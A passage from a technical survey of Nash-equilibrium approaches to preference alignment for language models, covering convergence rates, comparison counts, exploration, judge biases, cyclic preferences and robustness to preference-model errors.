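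Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove a rate that, unlike those above, depends on how cyclic the preferences are. They measure this by d, the largest error left after fitting the win rates as closely as possible with a sum of two numbers, one for each response. In each round of their algorithm, one player computes a penalised best response to the other, who then takes a mirror-descent step against that response. With the best step size, the divergence shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + τ²/d² per round.

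Koriyama and Liang describe their guarantee as sharper than earlier ones, which is true when preferences are nearly transitive or the penalty is strong, but not always. On the three-answer cycle, where d is 1/6, their factor is 1.36 at τ = 0.1, against 1.2 for Nash Mirror Prox. At τ = 0.01 it is only 1.0036, against 1.02. Choosing their step size also requires knowing d.

### Optimism and the original game

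Optimistic methods skip the trial step's fresh comparisons. They assume that the next payoffs will resemble the latest ones, as optimistic Hedge does when it counts the latest payoffs twice. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, apply this to language models in a method called ONPO. It keeps an auxiliary policy π′_t and alternates between two updates:

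$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi'_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_{t-1})},\qquad \pi'_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi'_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$$

The first update uses the previous win rates as a forecast, and the second corrects the auxiliary policy once the actual win rates are available. The forecast error depends on how far the policy has just moved, and a negative term for the same movement in the self-play analysis cancels this error. The duality gap therefore shrinks at a rate of 1/T, compared with 1/√T for ordinary mirror descent.

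However, this theorem covers the average policy, while ONPO outputs the last one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that last-iterate convergence may fail for ordinary mirror descent in their game, because the game has no KL penalty. They left the penalty out because it would add log-ratios between successive policies to the change in payoffs, and the negative term can't cancel those. They argue that the small steps already keep the model near its starting point, but small steps can add up to a large distance over a long run.

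Optimism can also make the last iterate converge. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* for optimistic multiplicative weights with no penalty. After an initial period, the auxiliary policy's divergence from a Nash policy of the original game shrinks at a linear rate. The result allows many equilibria, whereas an earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues (2020) required a unique one and had constants that grew exponentially as the equilibrium's smallest probability shrank.

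The main condition is that a Nash policy with full support exists. This holds for the three-answer cycle but is implausible for a language model, because every response would have to win exactly half the time against that policy, including strings of random tokens that should lose to any sensible answer.

The initial period can also be very long. Chen and colleagues' bound on it contains the factor N²/ε⁶, where N is the number of responses and ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the algorithm approaches. With ten responses and a uniform equilibrium, this factor alone is 100 million. Chen and colleagues believe their bounds are loose, and in their simulations with ten responses the method converged linearly on every preference matrix they tried.

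Some dependence on the game is unavoidable. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai et al., 2024) shows that the last iterate of a broad class of algorithms, including optimistic multiplicative weights, can converge arbitrarily slowly even when each player has only two options. This happens because the algorithms store the sum of all past payoffs, so a long run of payoffs favouring one option takes a long time to undo.

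Their two-option game can be turned into a preference game with four responses, though it isn't one already because it isn't symmetric. Each response specifies one option for each role, and the oracle's preference depends on the sum of the results in the two roles. Starting from a uniform policy, optimistic multiplicative weights then behaves exactly as it did in the original game, so the problem can also occur in preference games. Chen and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this because its constants depend on the game and can be arbitrarily bad.

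| Method | Policy that the theorem covers | Equilibrium | Rate with exact updates | Main condition or limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Last | Penalised game | KL of order 1/(τ²T) | Bound depends on the largest log-ratio to the reference policy |
| Nash-MD | Last | Penalised game | KL at most 8/(τ²(T+1)) | Step size must shrink |
| Magnetic mirror descent | Last | Penalised game | Linear, factor 1 + ητ | η ≤ τ/L² |
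| MPO, with a moving magnet | Last | Original game | Convergence without a rate in its main theorem | Must solve a series of penalised games |
| EGPO | Last | Penalised game | Linear | Needs uniformly drawn responses |
| Nash Mirror Prox | Last | Penalised game, or near the original one if τ is tiny | Linear, factor 1 + 2τ | τ < 1/2, two steps per iteration |
| ONPO | Average | Original game | Gap of order 1/T | Outputs the last policy, which the theorem doesn't cover |
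| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Last | Original game | Linear after an initial period | Needs a Nash policy with full support |

### When the policy is a neural network

These theorems treat each response's probability as a separate number the algorithm can set. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a rewritten version of the Mirror Prox paper, instead studies updates to shared parameters. Tiapkin and colleagues first show that online IPO and self-play updates match even on individual samples, apart from a constant factor and the clipping of extreme values. They then prove that online IPO's last iterate converges to the penalised equilibrium if τm ≥ G², where G limits how much the policy changes when the parameters do, and m measures how reliably a poor policy produces a large gradient. Like the condition on magnetic mirror descent, this requires the penalty to be strong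 enough to offset the opponent's movement.

It isn't clear whether the condition is necessary. Tiapkin and colleagues say it may be an artefact of the proof, but later say that online IPO's uneven progress in an experiment directly demonstrates that the condition is needed. Uneven progress is consistent with a real instability, but it doesn't rule out a better proof that avoids the condition.

Their remedy is again the proximal-point method, but with the original reference policy held fixed. Each outer step adds a second penalty for leaving the previous outer policy, which makes the inner game stable enough for policy gradients. The combined method converges to the equilibrium of the original penalised game for any τ up to 1. The proof still assumes a well-behaved parameterisation, such as a separate parameter for each response, which neural networks aren't guaranteed to satisfy. It also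 allows a residual error when the parameters can't represent the right updates.

Tiapkin and colleagues' practical method, Nash Prox, replaces the outer steps with a slowly updated copy of the model. On small games with random preferences, a neural-network policy trained this way came closer to equilibrium than online IPO, Nash-MD or EGPO, averaged over 25 random seeds. The penalty for moving away from the slow copy was ten times as strong as the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. EGPO's extra step did not stabilise training in this test.

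Chen and colleagues also tested neural policies on games with 100 responses. Optimistic multiplicative weights beat the other methods, while SPPO, MPO and ONPO failed to converge. These three methods require an inner optimisation, which was limited to ten gradient steps, so the failure may come from inaccurate updates rather than the methods themselves. Chen and colleagues' version of optimistic multiplicative weights drew its training pairs uniformly from all 100 responses, an advantage it couldn't have with a language model. They did not test it on a language model, citing a lack of computing resources.

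## How many comparisons does it take when preferences must be sampled?

The number of comparisons depends mostly on how much the responses have in common. With N unrelated responses, reducing the duality gap to ε takes on the order of N/ε² comparisons. Text has too many possible responses for this to be feasible, so guarantees for language models need a further assumption. Some assume that the reference policy gives every important response a reasonable probability, and others assume that a few features of each response determine its win rates.

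The convergence rates in the previous section are for planning, in which the algorithm knows every win rate exactly. In learning, the algorithm picks two responses and the oracle returns a single noisy verdict. Estimating even one win rate this way takes 2,500 comparisons to reach a standard error of one percentage point, which is barely enough to distinguish 52% from 50%. What the algorithm can learn also depends on which responses it picks. If the policy never generates a good response, that response never appears in a comparison, so the algorithm can't learn that it is good.

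In a game, exploration includes testing responses that look bad. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three responses. Suppose y₁ always beats y₂, y₁ and y₃ tie, and y₂ beats y₃ slightly more than half the time. An algorithm might drop y₂ early because it always loses to y₁, but only comparisons between y₂ and y₃ can show that y₃ has a weakness. The gap of a response depends on the response that beats it most often, which may itself be poor.

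### Rates for small games

With bandit feedback, each player sees only the result of the option it chose. Standard no-regret algorithms still shrink the gap of the average policy at a rate of t^(−1/2) after t comparisons. This rate is harder to achieve for the last iterate, because every policy along the way has to be good while the algorithm is still exploring. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel et al., 2026) proves that no algorithm can match it for the last iterate if the players can't see each other's choices.

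| What each player sees | Policy | Best possible rate | Extra comparisons needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own result | Average | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Its own result | Last, in expectation | t^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| Its own result | Last, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| The result and both choices | Last, with high probability | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |

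A player learns less from its wins and losses as its opponent approaches equilibrium, because the player's options start to earn nearly the same payoff. In the three-answer cycle, every response wins half the time against a uniform opponent, so a player who sees only wins and losses can't distinguish the cycle from a game in which every pair is a tie. If the player also sees which response the opponent gave, it can estimate each pair's win rate separately. Preference data always include this information, because the developer generates both responses.

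Hait and colleagues' algorithm, which achieves the rate in the last row, works in phases that double in length. At the start of each phase, it estimates the win rates from the previous phase's data, solves the estimated game with an added penalty, and uses the solution until the phase ends. The penalty is proportional to the sum of log(1/p(y)) over all responses. It becomes very large if any probability approaches zero, so the algorithm keeps comparing even bad responses. The gap is at most of order N²/√t, up to logarithms. On two simulated security games with 21 to 61 options per player, the algorithm beat five alternatives over 10 million rounds.

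*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves the bound to √(N/t), again up to logarithms, which is the best possible. However, the constants are large. With ten responses and 90% confidence, the first phase of Zhang's algorithm takes more than 40 million comparisons to guarantee a gap of at most half the largest possible.

These results matter most when a model serves users while it is still learning. If nobody uses the model until training ends, a developer can simply compare all pairs equally often and solve the estimated game once, and the gap of the final policy still falls like t^(−1/2).

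### From the number of responses to coverage

Zhang's lower bound of order N/ε², where N is the number of possible responses, comes from a case in which one response is better than the rest and trying the others reveals nothing about which one it is, so the only way to find it is to try them all. For 100-token responses, N is about 10^510. Hedge's bound depends only on ln N, but Hedge needs the payoff of every response in every round. When preferences must be sampled, the dependence on N becomes linear.

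Many theorists therefore measure difficulty by coverage instead. A fixed dataset must cover the Nash policy and also compare it with every alternative, a condition called unilateral coverage. Covering the Nash policy alone isn't enough, because if one response beats all the others, a dataset that compares it only with itself contains no evidence of this. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) cites earlier proofs that unilateral coverage is necessary and sufficient for a meaningful guarantee in zero-sum games. With ten responses and a clear winner, unilateral coverage requires data on nine pairs instead of all 45.

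The condition is easier to use with a KL penalty, though it still applies. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) shows that in a penalised game the learned policy stays close to the true equilibrium if the estimated payoffs are accurate on these comparisons. The data don't also have to cover the learned policy, which nobody knows in advance.

### Solving the game on a handful of samples

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, solve a small game for each prompt instead of one over all possible texts. Their method, Best-of-Nash, draws n responses from the reference policy, compares every pair with a preference model, and computes the Nash policy of the resulting n-by-n game. It then draws its answer from that policy. The language model's parameters never change. A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the exact solution with optimistic mirror-descent steps and returns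 the average of their policies. Averaging is easy here because each policy is a list of n probabilities.

Two quantities determine the guarantee. The first, ε, is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs drawn from the reference policy. The second is what Hosseini and colleagues call universal coverage:

$$C_{\rm uni}=\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}\right]$$

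If n is at least 4 ln(2/ε)·C_uni, the best rival's win rate against Best-of-Nash exceeds one half by at most 1.5 ε C_uni. There is also a proof that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

To see why coverage multiplies the error, suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among ten responses and the preference model is wrong about only one pair, predicting that y₁ beats y₂ 64% of the time when y₂ actually wins 64% of the time. The average error ε is only 0.04 because this pair comes up rarely. But if y₁ and y₂ are the two best responses, their comparison determines the equilibrium. With an ordinary reward, the corresponding bound grows only with the square root of coverage, and only one comparator policy needs to be covered.

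Universal coverage, C_uni, reintroduces a dependence on the number of possible responses. The policy that maximises the expression always gives the reference policy's least likely response, so C_uni is 1 divided by that response's probability, which is at least the number of possible responses. With ε = 0.01, the 64 samples used in the main experiments satisfy the theorem's condition only if there are at most three possible responses. The theorem covers every rival, and a guarantee restricted to rivals near the reference policy might avoid this problem.

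The experiments therefore have to be judged on their own. Hosseini and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 100 prompts from each of three datasets. A language-model judge compared the responses with the datasets' reference answers, and a draw counted as half a win.

| Dataset | Reference policy | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summarisation) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
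| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

On TLDR, Best-of-Nash roughly matched the same model fine-tuned with DPO. The differences between the two Nash methods are too small to conclude much from 100 prompts. The tests also measure success against fixed answers, so they don't show how well the best rival would do. Comparing all pairs among 64 responses takes 2,016 queries per prompt. The method also can't find a good response that the reference policy almost never produces.

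### Preferences that depend on a few features

Another way to escape N is to assume that similar responses have similar win rates. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe each response by a known list of d numbers, φ(y), and assume that

$$P(y\succ y')=\mu\big(\phi(y)^\top\Theta\,\phi(y')\big)$$

Here μ is a known increasing function, such as the logistic function, and Θ is an unknown d-by-d matrix. Swapping the two responses must reverse the preference, so Θ is skew-symmetric: each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. The matrix therefore has d(d−1)/2 independent unknown entries, or 4,950 for a hundred features, however many responses there are.

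This model can represent cycles, which a single score cannot. If the three answers in the cycle are evenly spaced around a circle and their two coordinates are used as features, the matrix has only one unknown number. The correct value for that number reproduces all the win rates in the cycle.

The KL penalty adds a second benefit, which a simplified version of Lee and colleagues' argument makes clear. Let π̂ be the equilibrium of the estimated penalised game, and let e be the largest error in any response's estimated win rate against π̂. Any policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so the estimate makes no error about π̂ against π̂. A rival can exploit errors only by moving away from π̂. If D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities, the errors are worth at most eD to the rival, while the penalty costs it at least τD²/2. So

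$$\text{rival's gain}\;\le\; eD-\frac{\tau}{2}D^2\;\le\;\frac{e^2}{2\tau}$$

Without the penalty, the gain could be as large as e. With e = 0.02 and τ = 0.1, the penalty lowers the limit from 2 percentage points to 0.2. When τ is only 0.01, the penalty doesn't lower the limit at all.

Estimation errors shrink roughly like 1/√t, and the gap depends on their square, so it shrinks roughly like 1/t. The sum of the gaps over T rounds therefore grows only logarithmically instead of like √T. Lee and colleagues prove that any strongly convex penalty (one that grows at least as fast as the squared distance) has this effect, not just the KL divergence.

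Their simplest algorithm compares a response from the equilibrium policy for the current estimate of Θ with one from a separate exploration policy, then refits Θ. Its total regret is at most of order d⁴(log T)²/(τC_min), where C_min measures how much the exploration policy's responses vary along the combination of features that varies least. An earlier bound for KL penalties needed no exploration policy but contained the factor e^(9/τ), which is about 10^39 at τ = 0.1.

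The new bound is still large. C_min is at most 1/d, so with 100 features the factor d⁴/C_min is at least 10 billion. A second algorithm, which explores first and then commits to one policy, uses the low rank of Θ to remove the d⁴, but its regret grows like √T. Both algorithms assume that the features are known, that a suitable exploration policy is available, and that the estimated game can be solved exactly. Lee and colleagues assume the exploration policy in order to separate the effect of the penalty from the problem of exploration.

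### Exploration in iterative training

INPO and similar methods explore only by sampling from the current policy, relying on changes in that policy to produce new responses. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that this can fail badly when the penalty is weak.

Suppose the reference policy gives probability p to a response that beats every other. Always giving that response incurs a KL penalty of τ ln(1/p) and raises the win rate by up to 1/2. If p = e^(−1/(4τ)), the penalty is 1/4, so the penalised equilibrium favours the response, but INPO must first sample it. At τ = 0.01, the chance of that is about one in 72 billion per sample. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which, at this τ, INPO has at least a 90% chance of making no substantial progress in 1.8 billion sampled pairs.

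Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) adds a reward term and a separate policy, called the explorer, to the mirror-descent regression. The term rewards the new policy for keeping the previous policy's responses likely, which stabilises the update. The explorer supplies one response in each new training pair. ENPO chooses the explorer so that its responses expose the largest disagreement between the current policy and some alternative that is still consistent with the existing data.

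With this explorer, total regret over T rounds grows like √T, and the bound depends polynomially on 1/τ instead of exponentially. The bound also depends on a coefficient that measures how hard the game is to explore. The proof assumes a finite set of policies that contains essentially every mirror-descent step the algorithm needs. It also requires about t³ comparisons in round t, which adds up to roughly 26 million over 100 rounds. The guaranteed gap shrinks only as the number of comparisons to the power −1/8, so halving the gap takes 256 times as many comparisons. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the number of comparisons.

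A variant called BENPO lowers the total gap over T rounds to order (log T)/τ. It fits an explicit preference model and uses an uncertainty bonus to pick opposing responses. The bonus is larger for comparisons that the data provide little information about. But BENPO needs an exact solver for the estimated game and a search over all responses to each prompt.

For language models, Nan and colleagues use DENPO, a version of ENPO that replaces the explorer with an approximation that needs less compute. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations of 20,000 prompts each, with three training runs per setting. The table shows average win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges responses against those of a fixed opponent. Before this training, the model scored 28.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.4% on Arena-Hard.

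| Step size η | INPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2 | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 45.8% | 44.3% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 267 | 44.2% | 45.5% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 533 | 39.6% | 47.5% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| 1,067 | 26.8% | 47.9% | 17.7% | 55.1% |

At the smallest step size, DENPO has no advantage. As the steps get larger, INPO deteriorates while DENPO mostly improves, and DENPO's best setting beats INPO's best by 2.1 and 4.3 points. The stabilising term could explain this pattern at least as well as better exploration could, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The penalty weight also falls in the last two rows, so those rows don't isolate the effect of step size.

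INPO, in the first row, used a penalty weight τ of 0.0025, which makes the e^(1/(4τ)) in the exponential lower bound about 10^43. Three iterations still raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 17 points. The starting model evidently produced enough good responses for ordinary sampling to find them and training to reinforce them.

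## What do the guarantees assume about preferences?

The proofs so far allow cyclic preferences, so they don't require a score for each response or transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). They do require that swapping the two responses reverses the oracle's preference, and that the oracle stays the same throughout training. For the resulting policy to be worth having, a single win rate pooled over everyone must be the right thing to maximise. If the oracle is a preference model, it must also be accurate on the responses the policy ends up giving, including ones that were rare in the preference model's training data.

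### Judges that favour one position

The first requirement is antisymmetry, which a language-model judge can violate by favouring whichever response it reads first. This bias is harmless if it adds the same amount to every comparison, including comparisons between identical responses, because all payoffs rise equally, but an uneven bias is a problem.

Suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂ 55% of the time, and the judge adds 15 percentage points to the win rate of whichever response is shown first. The developer always shows the learner's response first and counts identical responses as a tie. The learner then wins 70% of the time with y₁ against y₂ and 60% of the time with y₂ against y₁, so it does best by giving the response its opponent doesn't. The policy with the best guaranteed win rate gives y₁ only a third of the time, while self-play settles on a policy that gives y₁ two thirds of the time.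 With an unbiased judge, both policies would always give y₁.

Averaging over both orders recovers the correct 55% but takes twice as many queries. It doesn't help with biases unrelated to order. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer response is already antisymmetric, so averaging leaves its bias unchanged.

Preference models that read two responses together can have the same fault. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study games whose payoff is Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)), where Ψ can be almost any function, including one that represents a learned model's errors. They apply two standards from voting theory, Condorcet consistency and Smith consistency. A Condorcet-consistent method always gives the Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, if there is one. A Smith-consistent method gives only responses from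 the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it.

Assuming no exact ties between different responses, Shi and colleagues prove that the game is Condorcet consistent exactly when

$$\Psi(t)\ge\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t>\tfrac12,\qquad \Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t<\tfrac12$$

A preference model can therefore get every win rate wrong and still lead to the Condorcet winner, provided it gets every majority right and scores identical responses as a tie. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, Smith consistency also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(1/2). This is antisymmetry again. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee it, including PairRM and the model in Munos and colleagues' work.

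Their proof suggests an example in which the three-answer cycle gains a fourth response, y₄, which loses to each of the others by 49% to 51%. Suppose a model gets every majority right but records the cycle's 67% wins as 60%, while correctly recording the reverse comparisons as 33%. By the model's figures, each of the first three responses wins 47.8% of the time against an even mixture of those three, and y₄ wins 49%. The first player's equilibrium policy is then to always give y₄, the one response that a majority ranks below each of the others. With the correct win rates, the Nash policy never gives y₄.

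### An oracle that changes during training

The regret proof replaces the average win rate against a series of policies with the win rate against the average of those policies. This step is valid only if the same oracle judged every round.

Suppose raters always prefer A to B in the first half of training and always prefer B to A in the second half. A learner that gives A in the first half and B in the second wins half its comparisons against itself. Always giving A, or always giving B, would have won only a quarter of comparisons against the learner, so its average regret is −1/4, which is better than any theorem requires. But the average policy, an even mixture of A and B, now loses to B 75% of the time. The last policy happens to do well because it always gives B. Low regret still shows that no fixed policy would have done much better under the judgements made at the time, but it does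 not guarantee that the average policy does well under the current judgements.

Refitting the oracle during training creates this problem. Munos and colleagues argue that preference models need less refitting than reward models. They prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the training pairs. In the three-answer cycle, the response with the highest score therefore depends on which response that policy favoured. A preference model with enough capacity and data learns the same win probability of 2/3 for each pair, whichever policy generated the pairs. With limited data, its accuracy still depends on which pairs it has seen.

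### How common are cycles?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study when a reward can represent majority preferences. They require only that the response a majority prefers gets the higher score, a much weaker condition than the Bradley–Terry model imposes. If there are no ties, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

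Liu and colleagues then estimate how often cycles occur. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and a population is defined by the share of its members who hold each ranking. Liu and colleagues drew these shares uniformly at random and found that about 6% of the populations were cyclic. They also prove that with three or more raters whose rankings are random, the chance of avoiding a cycle falls exponentially as the number of responses grows.

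A preference cycle doesn't necessarily affect the solution. If one response beats every other (a Condorcet winner), the Nash policy always gives that response, even if some of the others form a cycle. The Nash policy mixes several responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues show that the probability of a Condorcet winner among n responses falls roughly like 1/√n with three raters and almost like 1/n with many raters.

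These rates come from a model in which each response has a weight. A rater builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining responses, with probabilities proportional to their weights. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits as the number of responses n grows, so every response's chance of being a rater's first choice shrinks towards zero. That may be reasonable for a request to write a poem, but it poorly describes a question with one correct answer and unlimited wrong ones, because raters remain likely to pick the correct answer first however many wrong ones are added.

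Evidence from real people is older and more general. Swamy and colleagues cite Amos Tversky's 1969 work on intransitive choices by individuals, and Munos and colleagues say researchers have long studied whether individuals' preferences are intransitive. For populations, Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found cycles in real data. Both works predate language models, so neither measures how often preferences are intransitive when people or models judge generated text.

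### When does dropping Bradley–Terry matter?

If a reward function explains all the preferences, the response with the highest reward is preferred to every other response. Swamy and colleagues note that, without a KL penalty, the Nash policy is then the reward-maximising policy. They also prove, with an example of three responses, that RLHF and DPO can fail to find the Nash policy when no reward function fits the preferences.

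Many real problems probably lie in between. Koriyama and Liang study payoffs made up of a difference between two scores and a small cyclic part. In that case, the penalised Nash policy stays close to an RLHF solution. The first step of their iterative algorithm is RLHF with each response's average payoff against the reference policy as its reward. The second step captures the main effect of the cyclic part. When preferences are nearly transitive, the result should therefore differ modestly from RLHF, and most of the difference should appear within two iterations.

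However, a KL penalty or another restriction on the policy can give the two objectives different optimal policies, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, y₁, y₂ and y₃ have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must produce y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. A strong KL penalty might roughly enforce such a ratio.

| Allowed policy | Expected reward | Win rate against the other policy |
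|---|---|---|
| y₁ two thirds of the time, y₂ one third | 0.73 | 49.5% |
| Always y₃ | 0.69 | 50.5% |

The first policy earns more reward because y₂ has a very high score, but the second wins more often because each comparison y₂ wins counts as only one win, however large its lead.

This disagreement comes from using win probabilities as payoffs, and a game can use other payoffs. If the payoff is the log-odds, log(P/(1−P)), it equals the difference between two rewards under Bradley–Terry preferences. Koriyama and Liang's result implies that the penalised Nash policy then equals the RLHF solution. Shi and colleagues show that the game with log-odds payoffs is also Smith consistent when preferences are cyclic. So a developer can keep the reward-based solution when a reward exists and still handle cyclic preferences. But log-odds have no upper limit, so a nearly unanimous comparison can dominate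 training, and regret bounds for payoffs in a fixed range no longer apply.

### Does the Nash policy represent different groups?

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy reflects diverse preferences better than reward maximisation does. They test this by changing the group sizes in the three-answer cycle. The group that prefers y₂ to y₁ has a share of 1/3 − ε, and the other two groups have 1/3 + ε/2 each. The Nash policy becomes

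$$\pi^*=\big(\tfrac13+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2},\;\tfrac13+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2},\;\tfrac13-\varepsilon\big)$$

which changes smoothly with ε. Reward maximisation always gives y₁ if ε is slightly above zero and always gives y₂ if it is slightly below.

The jump occurs only without a KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, RLHF at ε = 0.01 stays close to uniform, giving the three responses 37%, 30% and 33% of the time.

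More importantly, the Nash probabilities don't match the groups. Here they are for ε = 0.1:

| What the group prefers | Size of the group | How often the policy gives its preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| y₂ to y₁ | 23.3% | 38.3% |
| y₁ to y₃ | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| y₃ to y₂ | 38.3% | 23.3% |

The smallest group sees its preferred response far more often than in proportion to its size, and one of the larger groups sees its own less often as a result. This is because the probability of each response depends on the size of the majority between the other two. When the first group shrinks, y₂'s majority over y₁ weakens, so the policy gives y₃ less often.

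The smooth change also depends on the cycle. If there are only two responses, the Nash policy always gives A when 51% of people prefer A, and always gives B when 49% do. Swamy and colleagues motivate their method with a population split evenly between two options, where a slight error in the reward model leads to a policy that nearly always picks one of them and leaves half the population unsatisfied. The Nash policy doesn't solve that problem. At an exact tie, every policy is a Nash policy, but the slightest majority for A makes "always A" the only one. Condorcet consistency requires this, so a method that satisfies it can't also protect a 49% minority.

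Shi and colleagues prove a limit on using a different payoff to produce proportional representation. They consider preference matching, where the policy must exactly match a target that accounts for the full range of preferences. No smooth payoff function of the pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that does this, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. They mention a different approach, MaxMin-RLHF, which models the population as a mixture of groups to account for minority opinion.

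Win rates also don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose 51% of users value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone reports their preference accurately, the Nash policy always gives A, with an average value of 0.51, although B would have averaged 0.95. Voting theorists call this loss distortion, and measure it by the worst possible ratio between the best achievable average value and the average value of the chosen outcome. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the concept to preference optimisation. Noise in the labels can reduce the loss. If the users who mildly prefer A pick it only 60% of the time, while the others always pick B, then A wins just 31% of comparisons and the Nash policy switches to B.

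If the same policy is a Nash policy for each of two populations, it remains one when a developer pools their data, because it wins at least half the time in both populations and therefore in any mixture of them. Swamy and colleagues consider this useful for reusing preference datasets.

Winning half of all comparisons is also a relative standard. If raters prefer a confident false answer to an honest admission of ignorance, the Nash policy gives the false answer. Koriyama and Liang add that the game prepares the policy for the worst possible rival, and doubt that this pessimism always suits a generative model. A user who asks once gets one response, and in the three-answer cycle another response would still beat it two thirds of the time.

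### When the preference model is wrong

The KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a preference model's mistakes, but only if it is strong enough. Suppose the reference policy gives a sensible answer 99% of the time and a strange one 1% of the time. People prefer the sensible answer 90% of the time, but the preference model was trained on few strange answers and predicts that the strange one wins 90% of the time. Without the penalty, the Nash policy always gives the strange answer. With a penalty weight τ of 0.2, the equilibrium policy gives it 7% of the time, rising to 36% at τ = 0.1 and 97% at τ = 0.05. At τ = 0.0025, a value Nan and colleagues used for INPO, the penalty would offer practically no protection.

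In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) apply this remedy to SPPO, which has no penalty for leaving the original model. They point out that PairRM, the preference model in SPPO's experiments, has only 0.4 billion parameters and may be wrong about unfamiliar responses. Their method adds λR(π, π_ref) to SPPO's loss, where R can be any of several measures of distance from the reference policy. The weight λ corresponds to τ = λ/(2η), which follows from setting the gradient to zero at a policy that training no longer changes. With SPPO's η of 1,000, λ = 1 therefore amounts to a penalty weight τ of only 0.0005.

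The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), which is large when the policy often gives responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is large when the policy rarely gives responses that the reference policy often gives. In experiments on Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Tang and colleagues found that a stronger forward KL penalty shortened responses, while reverse KL raised the raw win rate. Combining the two worked best on Mistral, and RSPO with tuned penalties beat plain SPPO on the benchmarks.

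RSPO's last iterate provably converges to the equilibrium of the game with penalty R if the step size is small enough and responses are sampled from the current policy. The proof requires R to curve at least as strongly as the distance measure in the mirror-descent step. Reverse KL meets this condition. Forward KL generally doesn't, because it curves too weakly between two responses once the policy makes both more likely than the reference policy does.

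All these penalties discourage rare responses, whether or not the preference model is wrong about them. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, model the preference model's error directly. They consider every set of win rates within a distance ρ of the estimates, where the distance is a KL divergence summed over all pairs of responses. The policy maximises its win rate against the worst combination of rival and win rates. If the true win rates are within ρ of the estimates, this worst-case win rate is a guaranteed minimum, apart from the KL penalties. It can never exceed one half, because a rival can copy the policy.

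For example, suppose the estimate is that A beats B 55% of the time. A radius of ρ = 0.02 allows the true win rate to be anywhere from about 45% to 65%. Always giving A guarantees a win rate of only 45%, because B may be the better response. Giving A 75% of the time and B 25% raises the guarantee to about 46%. The robust policy therefore mixes the two responses when the evidence for A is weak, whereas the ordinary Nash policy always gives A because it is computed as if the 55% estimate were certain.

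Finding the exact robust policy is computationally hard in general, because the worst rival depends on the worst win rates and vice versa. Ahmed and colleagues therefore solve an approximate game with four players, which control the policy, the rival, the win rates and a penalty γ for moving the win rates away from the estimates. Optimistic mirror descent shrinks the duality gap of this game at rate 1/√T for the average iterate. The proof requires τγ to be at least 1/4 throughout, and the loss from the approximation can then be as large as ρ times the smallest allowed γ. With ρ = 0.02, that is up to 5 percentage points at τ = 0.1 and up to 50 at τ = 0.01, unless a further condition holds that makes the approximation exact.

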